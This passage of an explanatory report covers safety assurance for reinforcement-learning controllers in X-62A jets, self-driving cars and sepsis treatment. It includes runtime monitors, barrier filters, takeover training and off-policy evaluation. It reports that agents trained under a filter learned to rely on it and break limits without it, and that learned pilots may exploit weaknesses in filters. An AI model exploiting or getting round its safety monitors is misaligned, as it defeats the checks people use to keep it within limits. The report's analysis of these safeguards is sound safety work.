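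The officials did not release the flight data behind these statements, and they withheld the results of the dogfights on security grounds. They also did not say how often the automatic limits changed or stopped an agent's command, so the clean record may be due more to the limits than to the agents. The number of flights is uncertain too, since Kohler gives 21 as the total and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began. Even if all 21 passed without a takeover, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13% of flights, and the software kept changing between flights.

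In Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), Valpiani said that there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

### Flights in 2025 and 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, pointed out that the X-62A flights had not used real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since flown it with a real sensor. In the HAVE HEAT tests in April 2026, an agent used infrared data to steer the X-62A towards a live target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, but omits the number of attempts and how the agent was trained.

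A parallel set of tests, HAVE HOLIDAYS, included stronger safety rules to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users. These are the new flights most relevant to safety, but Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* contains no measurements. The X-62A is also receiving a radar and more computing capacity.

The VENOM programme has converted standard F-16s to carry agents without changing the jets' core software. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying one of them in Florida. A pilot on board monitors the agent and can switch between human and AI control. These aircraft will next test agents for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which is working towards combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range.

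### Runtime assurance

Engineers have published much more about methods for limiting a learned controller than about the ACE agents themselves. The general approach is runtime assurance, in which a separate system monitors the controller as it runs and intervenes to keep the machine within its limits. The F-16 and F-35 already use this approach to protect human pilots. Their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls it level and pulls it up.

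The simplest version, the Simplex architecture, has a learned controller, a monitor and a trusted backup controller. At each step it works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it took that action.
3. From that predicted position, the monitor simulates a recovery by the backup controller.
4. If the whole recovery stays within the limits, the proposed action goes ahead. If not, the backup controller takes over now, and keeps control until a proposal passes the check.

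Suppose an aircraft is diving at 50 metres per second and the backup needs 125 metres of height to level out. The monitor checks once a second. At 180 metres above the minimum altitude, another second of diving would leave 130 metres, so the dive may continue. At 160 metres, it would leave only 110, so the backup takes over. If the monitor waited until the aircraft reached the minimum altitude, no controller could keep the aircraft from dropping below it.

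The states from which the aircraft can always stay within its limits form a control invariant set. The monitor above checks whether the aircraft is in this set by simulating a recovery. Designers can instead compute the set in advance, which makes each check faster, but it is hard to describe the set exactly, without making it too small.

The main attraction of this architecture is that the safety proof needs to cover only the monitor, the backup and the aircraft's response to them, which are much simpler than the neural network.

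A formal shield applies the same idea before the policy chooses. Engineers build a simplified model with a finite number of states, and a program works out which actions leave the aircraft able to stay safe afterwards. The policy may choose only from those actions. For example, suppose that a dive loses 20 metres of height, pulling out loses another 10, and the aircraft must not go below 100 metres. At 130 metres, the shield permits a dive. At 120 metres, it doesn't, because the dive would end at 100 metres and the pull-out at 90. The result is exact for the model, but the number of states grows quickly as engineers add speed, direction and other aircraft.

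### Control barrier functions

Switching to a backup can be abrupt, and it interrupts the task. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a formula, *h*, that measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which the margin changes and α (alpha) sets how quickly the aircraft may use it up. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink.

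If the altitude floor is 100 metres and the aircraft is at 110 metres, the margin *h* is 10 metres. For simplicity, the action here is the vertical speed itself. With α at 0.5 per second, the aircraft may approach the floor at no more than half its margin per second, which is 5 metres per second. If the policy commands a descent at 12 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 5 metres per second. The filter would leave a descent at 3 metres per second, or any climb, unchanged.

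| Altitude | Margin | Fastest permitted descent | Command of 12 m/s becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m | 30 m | 15 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 110 m | 10 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 104 m | 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 101 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

If the policy keeps commanding a descent of 12 metres per second from 110 metres, the margin above the floor after *t* seconds is 10e<sup>−0.5t</sup> metres. The aircraft is at 103.7 metres after two seconds and keeps approaching the floor without reaching it. Without the filter, it would pass the floor after 0.83 seconds.

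With several controls, such as roll and pitch, many different actions may satisfy the condition. The filter then picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. Ma, Yang and Lu (2026), in *ParallelCBF*, a software toolkit for training drones, write this as

$$\min_u \tfrac12\lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h+\alpha h\ge 0,$$

where *u*<sub>nom</sub> is the proposed action and *u* the one that the drone carries out.

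With α at 2 per second, the aircraft at 110 metres could descend at up to 20 metres per second, so the filter would allow the commanded 12 metres per second and brake later and harder. A lower α gives gentler corrections but makes the filter intervene further from the floor.

### A barrier filter in flight

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe testing a filter based on this theory on the X-62A in September 2024. The filter supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and where the aircraft could go. The team completed 14 test points over five flights.

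Their filter, Guardrails, simulates a recovery as a Simplex monitor does, but then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching between them:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta h}\ \text{ for } h\ge 0.$$

Here *h* is the smallest margin during the simulated recovery, and β (beta) sets how early the backup gains influence. In the altitude example, suppose β is 0.1 per metre and the backup simply flies level. With a margin of 10 metres, the backup has a 37% share, and the commanded descent rate falls from 12 metres per second to 7.6. With a margin of 1 metre, it falls to 1.1. The real backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.

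The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through each in turn. At the edge of the permitted airspace, Guardrails turned the jet parallel to the boundary and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot commanded a roll towards the forbidden side. When the pilot turned away from a limit, control returned smoothly.

The acceleration limits held less exactly. The filter's commands always stayed within the permitted range of 0.2 to 4 g, but the measured acceleration exceeded the limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft did not follow the commands exactly as the model predicted. Singletary and colleagues still count every test as a success, but the overshoots show that the guarantee covers the filter's commands and not how exactly the aircraft follows them.

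The filter also had drawbacks. It became active relatively far from the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. A stronger response would reduce the bobbing but take more control from the pilot. The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests, which none of the filter's limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the jet's pitch and angle of attack.

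A filter protects only against the dangers its designers have listed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a formal hazard analysis to choose the limits for a neural network that flies in formation.

These flights did not test the filter on a learned pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) did so in simulation, using a controller trained by RL and a detailed model of the X-62A that included time delays. After tuning, the filter kept the aircraft within its limits. A learned pilot may also find weaknesses in a filter that a human would miss, like those the Road Runner software found in its Blocker.

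### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee applies to a model of the aircraft. Guardrails treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and assumes that the nose always points in the direction of travel. It also assumes that acceleration follows a command with a simple lag and never overshoots, but the flights contradicted this. To correct the problem, Singletary and colleagues propose either stricter limits on the commands or a more detailed model of the controls.

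Delay can make the simple rule in the altitude example fail. Suppose the aircraft is already descending at 12 metres per second when it reaches 110 metres. It takes half a second to respond, and can then change its vertical speed by 10 metres per second each second. It loses 6 metres before it responds and another 7.2 while it levels out, so it reaches 96.8 metres even if the filter orders level flight at once. The rule fails because it leaves out the time the aircraft needs to change its vertical speed.

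The usual remedy is to subtract the stopping distance from the margin. Ma and colleagues do this with a second barrier, whose margin shrinks as speed rises to allow for slow controls and braking distance. In the example, the filter would subtract 13.2 metres at a descent of 12 metres per second, so it would begin to act well before 110 metres.

Sensor errors shift the limit. If the altimeter reads 3 metres too high, the filter will let the aircraft settle at 97 metres while the display shows 100. Designers can raise the floor by the largest error they expect, though this reduces the usable airspace. A larger error, or a sensor that freezes, needs a separate check and a fallback that does not depend on that sensor. The backup manoeuvre also has to remain possible. A level turn towards another aircraft would satisfy an altitude limit but could still end in a collision.

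### Training with and without a filter

A filter can also protect an agent while it learns, but the agent may come to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested this on 880 agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), which has a co-author from the Air Force Research Laboratory. They trained ten agents in each setup, with different random seeds, and tested each one 100 times with the filter on and off. Earlier comparisons were often unfair, for instance because only the safe method was tuned. When Hamilton and colleagues removed such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

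In one task, a simulated spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of another at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft got closer. The results below are for the PPO training algorithm with a Simplex filter whose safe set was defined in advance.

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps over a limit per trial, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
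| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking a limit | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, learning from the corrected action | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Agents trained with a filter and no penalty learned to fly too fast and let the filter slow them down. Their success rate alone would not show this dependence, because they docked almost as often without the filter. But without it, they broke a speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average trial. Penalizing the agents during training each time the filter intervened almost removed this habit.

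In other setups, the dependence also showed in the success rate. With a filter that simulated recoveries, agents trained without a penalty docked in 92% of trials with the filter on and 34% with it off. The penalty narrowed the gap to 73% with the filter on and 46% with it off. In a three-dimensional version of the task, agents trained with the penalty did equally well with the filter on or off. Whether an agent became dependent also varied with the random seed, so a developer can't assume that a training method that worked once will work again.

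PPO is an on-policy method, which means it improves a policy using actions that the policy itself chose. The filter's corrections were not the policy's choices, which is why the last row of the table seems to contradict Bista's advice to learn from the action that the machine carried out. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore recommends that on-policy methods record the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment. Off-policy methods can learn from another controller's actions, so they may use either the proposed action or the one carried out. Recording the proposal also explains the dependence on the filter because, as in the Atari games, the policy has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals unless they are penalized.

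Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that training with a penalty and no filter was the most consistently effective method. A well-designed reward may therefore matter more than a filter in a simulator. They recommend using a filter with a penalty when training itself must be safe.

More recent work supports training with the filter if it will stay on afterwards. In *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter along with the policy, a policy that had not learned to work through the filter performed worse and was slightly less safe. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers that also decide how long to wait before their next command. When the researchers removed both the filter and its penalty, the average wait in a pole-balancing task fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds, and a simulated quadrotor strayed about three times as far from its target state. The experiment does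 not separate the effects of the two removals.

*Safety Filtering While Training* argues that an agent's dependence on its safety filter is not a problem as long as the filter is always on in use. For an aircraft, a filter failure is therefore a reason to take control away from the agent. If a broken altimeter disables the filter and the agent keeps flying, nothing will stop an agent that has learned to descend too fast from doing so. Testing the agent in a simulator with the filter off would show how quickly the safety pilot or a backup controller would have to act after such a failure.

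## Human supervision of self-driving cars

A safety driver in a self-driving test car, like a safety pilot in the X-62A, watches software that usually performs well and may have only a second or two to take control when it does not. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Researchers have since used drivers' takeovers to train RL driving policies. Companies such as Waymo now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

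### The fatal test crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a converted Volvo XC90, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its account concerns object classification, path prediction and fixed braking rules, so the crash is evidence about how people supervise automation, not about RL.

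| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
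| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not track her steady walk across the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The sensors detected her in time, but the software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened.

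### The braking that Uber limited or switched off

Uber's software delayed braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber wanted to prevent violent stops for false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. After the delay, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

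Removing the pause would have made little difference by itself. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately, within Uber's limits, would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the braking had to build up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber began allowing after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could have acted as a simple form of runtime assurance. Uber's conversion disabled both whenever its software was driving. The two companies thought their radars might interfere with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to prioritize one of two sets of commands.

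Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its emergency braking switched on and no response from the driver. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the benefit. However, in a separate closed-course test, the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

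Uber switched Volvo's systems back on before resuming road tests. According to Fortune (2019), Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### What the operator and the company were doing

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. One glance, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, lasted 26.5 seconds. Just before the crash, the operator looked down for five seconds while the car travelled about 100 metres. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the collision.

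The operator told investigators that the tablet used to report on the software had been the distraction. The audit trail showed that this was wrong. The tablet's log showed no interaction at the time, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on the operator's phone throughout the trip. Uber also had a camera facing the operator, but its recordings could protect people only if someone reviewed them.

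Uber's supervisors seldom checked recordings of operators, and usually only after someone reported a possible breach of the rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had received an award for good performance. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more test cars.

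The operator broke a clear rule, but the NTSB also blamed automation complacency, in which the person responsible for an automated system fails to monitor it adequately. Research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring has found this repeatedly, and people detect fewer failures when a system seldom fails. Better software can therefore make its supervisor less reliable. Suppose that software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 95% of them, so that one error gets through every 20,000 miles. If the software improves tenfold but the bored driver now catches only half of its errors, they still get through at the same rate.

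A warning makes the driver's task easier, but drivers still need time to regain control. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) recorded how 41 drivers, with an average age of 23, responded in a simulator during the first seconds after taking over from automation, which it treats as a period of higher risk. A screen prompted these drivers to take over, whereas in the Tempe crash the first alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.

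After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that these changes begin to address the failures of oversight. Testing how often operators miss staged hazards with and without these changes would provide stronger evidence.

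### Training a driving policy with takeovers

The software can also learn from takeovers, as in robot training. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a policy with their method HACO in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. One person sat at a steering wheel and took over when a crash seemed likely. Training lasted about 50 minutes, and the person was in control for 28% of the steps.

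In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) recruited five students to train policies with PVP, an earlier version of the method used to train the delivery robot. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended PVP to also estimate how much the outcome of each action could vary, and called the result H-DSAC.

All three studies compared the guided policy with RL algorithms that learned from a reward without human guidance, and the table shows one of these algorithms beside each guided method. Crashes include collisions with obstacles such as traffic cones. Nobody supervised the policies during the tests.

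| Method | Training steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Crashes per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, guided | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SAC, alone | 1 million | 2,768 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
| PVP, guided | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 86% |
| TD3, alone | 1 million | 1,740 | 1.7 | 0.47 | 70% |
| H-DSAC, guided | 50,000 | 32 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 83% |
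| DSAC, alone | 1 million | 7,440 | 7.4 | 0.47 | 77% |

SAC had about 90 times as many crashes in training as HACO, but it also trained for far more steps. Per 1,000 steps, it had less than three times as many, and PVP crashed slightly more often than TD3. The per-step comparison is somewhat unfair to HACO and PVP, the human-guided methods, because SAC and TD3 did much of their driving after they had learned the basics. Even so, much of the reduction in total crashes comes from faster learning, which leaves less time to crash.

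The finished policies were not consistently safer either. HACO crashed about as often as SAC, and PVP crashed almost twice as often per drive as TD3, though PVP completed more drives. In the HACO study, a human driver crashed 0.16 times per drive and completed 98% of drives.

The results also vary between experiments. When Peng, Mo and colleagues tested HACO with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, it crashed 130 times in 40,000 training steps and then completed only 14% of test drives. The difference could be due to the person, the controls or chance. *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a study with more people, 40 in total. Its method gives a person's action more weight when the software estimates that the action is better than its own, and less weight as training goes on. The paper reports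 better training without the need for expert drivers.

The way software scores a takeover can produce strange behaviour. Li, Peng and Zhou penalised their driving policy for causing takeovers, basing the penalty on how far the software's action differed from the person's. When they removed the penalty, the policy drove straight for the edge of the road, because the person's corrections raised its estimate of success. With a fixed penalty for every takeover, the trained policy stayed at its starting point. The original penalty avoided both problems, but the policy picked up the supervisor's habit of slowing down in dangerous situations and often gave way unnecessarily at junctions.

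### From the simulator to the road

HACO had 30 crashes in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, with an attentive person at the wheel. That rate is acceptable in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, but would be intolerable on a road. A person supervising in a simulator also has no fear of injury and sees a simplified scene.

In the PVP study, no session lasted more than an hour, and participants rested for at least three hours afterwards. Peng, Mo and colleagues state that their method assumes an attentive person throughout training, a condition that was not met in Tempe. They also removed random variation from the policy's actions because participants found a jittery car exhausting to supervise.

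A display can make the supervisor's job easier. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) showed five students the path the software was about to take, so they could step in before a dangerous move. Such a display depends on the software's prediction being right. In Tempe, a display of the planned path would have shown no conflict until just over a second before impact.

Li, Wang and colleagues also trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, with a driver ready to take over. The vehicle made 100,000 decisions at ten per second, which takes just under three hours. Takeovers became less frequent, increased when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and then fell again. After about 80,000 decisions, the vehicle could complete the route without help, and it later drove a second route it had not trained on. The paper does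 not report the number of crashes, drivers or test runs for the road experiment, so it shows that the method can work on a road but not how safe it is.

Researchers still usually test such methods in simulators. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used two simulators and added simulated disturbances to the car's systems. Other recent work, including *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) and *Improving While Deployed* (2026), uses takeover data to improve driving models after their initial training. For all of these methods, we lack counts of harms on real roads under supervisors who work full shifts.

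### Remote staff and the limits of disclosure

Waymo's passenger cars have no safety driver, but staff can help them remotely. Brown (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, describes how a car in an unclear situation, such as a construction zone with confusing signs, can request help. A specialist sees its sensor data and gives general guidance, such as to proceed slowly in the rightmost lane. The car then steers and brakes on its own.

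This arrangement suits decisions that can wait. It could not have replaced the driver in Tempe, where the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. It also depends on the car detecting when it needs help, as the agent must in Overman and Bayati's game. Mistaking a closed lane for an open one would not trigger a request.

Brown credits human oversight for Waymo's safety record, but the article is a second-hand account and gives no figures for how often remote staff receive requests for help, how quickly they answer or how often their advice is wrong. Without these figures, readers cannot separate the staff's contribution to safety from the driving software's.

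Disclosure rules were weak at the time of the Tempe investigation. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but published no evaluation of them. The NTSB recommended that the agency make the self-assessments compulsory for road tests and check whether each one provided for adequate monitoring of operators.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports two incidents behind the decision. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway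 rides in its other markets too, but continued to test on freeways with people at the wheel.

Waymo had tried to fix the problem before. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company stopped freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July. Potter (2026) adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the June recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

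Waymo also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some had passed school buses that were showing red lights and a stop arm, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions another recall, of more than 3,000 cars, over a software fault that led some into standing water. Waymo filed two more recalls within days of the freeway ban, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

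The statements from Waymo and the DMV in these reports do not explain which part of the software failed, whether a separate check should have stopped the cars, or whether any car sent a help request to remote staff. They also do not mention RL. The freeway incidents are therefore evidence about Waymo's whole system and its earlier fixes, not evidence for or against using RL to train driving software.

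### What a crash rate can and cannot show

Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than the freeway incidents suggest. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Potter also quotes a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. These results depend on the human driving used for comparison, since crash rates vary by city, road type and time of day.

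A crash rate per mile is more informative than a crash count. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 by 19 November. Without the miles each company drove, we can infer little from these counts about which is safest. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell. For example, if a fleet goes from 20 crashes in 10 million miles to 60 in 40 million, the count triples while the rate falls by a quarter.

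A fleet can also have a low overall injury-crash rate despite a serious weakness in rare situations. If one mile in 10,000 passed through a closed work zone, and injury crashes were 100 times as frequent there as elsewhere, the fleet's overall rate would rise by only about 1%, and an 82% reduction would still round to 82%. A car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone does not affect the injury-crash rate. The DMV acted on such near misses, which are the kind of early warning that Bragg and Habli recommended.

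The overall crash rate also does not isolate the effect of any one safeguard, because it combines the effects of the driving software, emergency braking, remote staff, the choice of roads and the behaviour of other drivers. If Waymo's crash rate changes after it leaves the freeways, the change of roads may fully explain the difference. Waymo also changed its software during the 270 million miles, so the overall rate is not the crash rate of the current version.

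Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash isolated the effect of emergency braking by keeping the car, its speed and the pedestrian's movements close to those of the real crash. A company could test the effect of remote staff in the same way, by replaying real requests for help and comparing what the car did with what it would have done without an answer. Such replays show the benefit only in the chosen situations, so the developer still needs to know how often those situations occur.

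### What disengagement counts measure

Companies that test with a safety driver can also count disengagements, when the software stops driving and a person takes over. A simple count combines disengagements that have different causes. The NTSB reports that the driver of an Uber car could disengage the software by braking, steering, accelerating, pressing a knob or even unfastening the seat belt. The software could also hand over control because the car was leaving its mapped area or because a sensor or the data recording had failed.

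The fatal trip in Tempe had two disengagements. In the first, about 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator, who took control three seconds later and switched the software back on ten seconds after that. The second came 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. Both count equally in a total of disengagements, which doesn't include the long periods when the operator looked away.

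Counts of driver takeovers are most useful within one test programme, on the same routes and with the same instructions to drivers. A sudden rise after an update may indicate a new fault. Comparisons between companies are much less reliable, because companies may test on different roads, such as quiet suburban streets or city centres, and may differ in how soon they tell drivers to take over when in doubt. To learn about safety, a developer has to sort the takeovers by cause and estimate how many would have ended in a collision, for instance by replaying them in a simulator.

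A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its count of driver takeovers is zero however badly it drives. The nearest equivalents are requests to remote staff, stops in traffic and interventions by police or passengers. A record of these would also need to include times when a car should have requested help but did not, as may have happened when the three Waymo cars drove into the construction zone.

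## Doctors checking learned advice on sepsis treatment

Doctors in intensive care usually have minutes to consider advice on a drug dose, so they can approve or reject each recommendation before it affects the patient. But they can't easily tell whether the advice is good. In sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. Sepsis often causes dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors raise with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment can starve organs of blood, while too much fluid can build up in the lungs and too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke.

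### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is an offline RL system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals. Unlike some health-coaching software, it does not keep learning while in use.

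The researchers split each record into four-hour steps, covering up to three days around the onset of sepsis. They described the patient at each step with 48 variables, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar descriptions into 750 states.

An action combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 possible actions. The lowest level of each is no dose, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that doctors had given. The middle fluid level, for example, covers 50 to 180 millilitres over four hours.

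The only reward came at the end. In the training data, it was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, treated these frequencies as probabilities, and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the software from recommending treatments that doctors had rarely tried.

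The researchers built 500 models this way and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. On the test hospitals' records, its policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. On average, it recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

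### How a few patients can decide the estimate

The value of 84.5 is an estimate, since no patient received treatment from the AI Clinician. The researchers calculated it by importance weighting, a form of off-policy evaluation that gives patients more weight if their doctors acted as the new policy would have. In its common form, the weight *w* of patient *i* and the estimated value of the policy are

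$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For each decision, the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors would choose it. Multiplying the fractions for all of a patient's decisions gives the weight. *R* is the patient's outcome, here 100 or −100. The AI Clinician always recommends a single action, so one disagreement would reduce a patient's weight to zero. To avoid this, the researchers evaluated a softened version that takes the recommended action 99% of the time.

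As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 patients each need three decisions and that doctors choose each of five doses equally often. The new policy gives its preferred dose a probability of 99% and each of the others 0.25%. Each time a doctor's decision matches the policy's preferred dose, it multiplies the patient's weight by 0.99/0.2, or 4.95, and any other decision multiplies it by 0.0025/0.2, or 0.0125.

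| Decisions on which the doctor agreed with the policy | Patients | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 121 | 97% |
| 2 | 96 | 0.31 | 3% |
| 1 | 384 | 0.0008 | 0.03% |
| 0 | 512 | 0.000002 | Almost none |

The result depends almost entirely on eight patients. One more death among them would lower the estimate by about 24 points, almost as much as the 27.6-point gap between the AI Clinician and the doctors. One more death among the 512 patients in the bottom row would have no noticeable effect. Longer treatment makes the problem worse, because with ten decisions per patient, only about one patient in ten million would match the policy throughout.

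The effective sample size expresses how many equally weighted patients would carry the same amount of information:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the effective sample size is 8.5 patients. Real data can be just as lopsided. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated an offline RL policy for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. Its data covered 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.2% of the total. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10%.

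Statisticians have developed steadier estimators, such as doubly robust methods, which combine the importance weights with a model's predictions of what would happen to each patient. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that these methods reduce random variation but still depend on the effective sample size. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four importance-weighting estimators on sepsis data, including two doubly robust ones, and judged this whole class of methods unreliable for the task.

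### Confounding and the dispute over the AI Clinician

Even with millions of patients, the estimate can be wrong if the records omit something that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. This is confounding. Suppose that doctors treat most severe cases and few mild ones, and that the treatment helps both groups:

| | Deaths in mild cases | Deaths in severe cases | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
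| Treated | 4 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 364 of 1,000 |
| Untreated | 45 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 105 of 1,000 |

Treatment cuts the death rate from 5% to 4% in mild cases and from 60% to 40% in severe ones. But if the records omit severity, untreated patients appear to do far better, and the software learns to withhold treatment.
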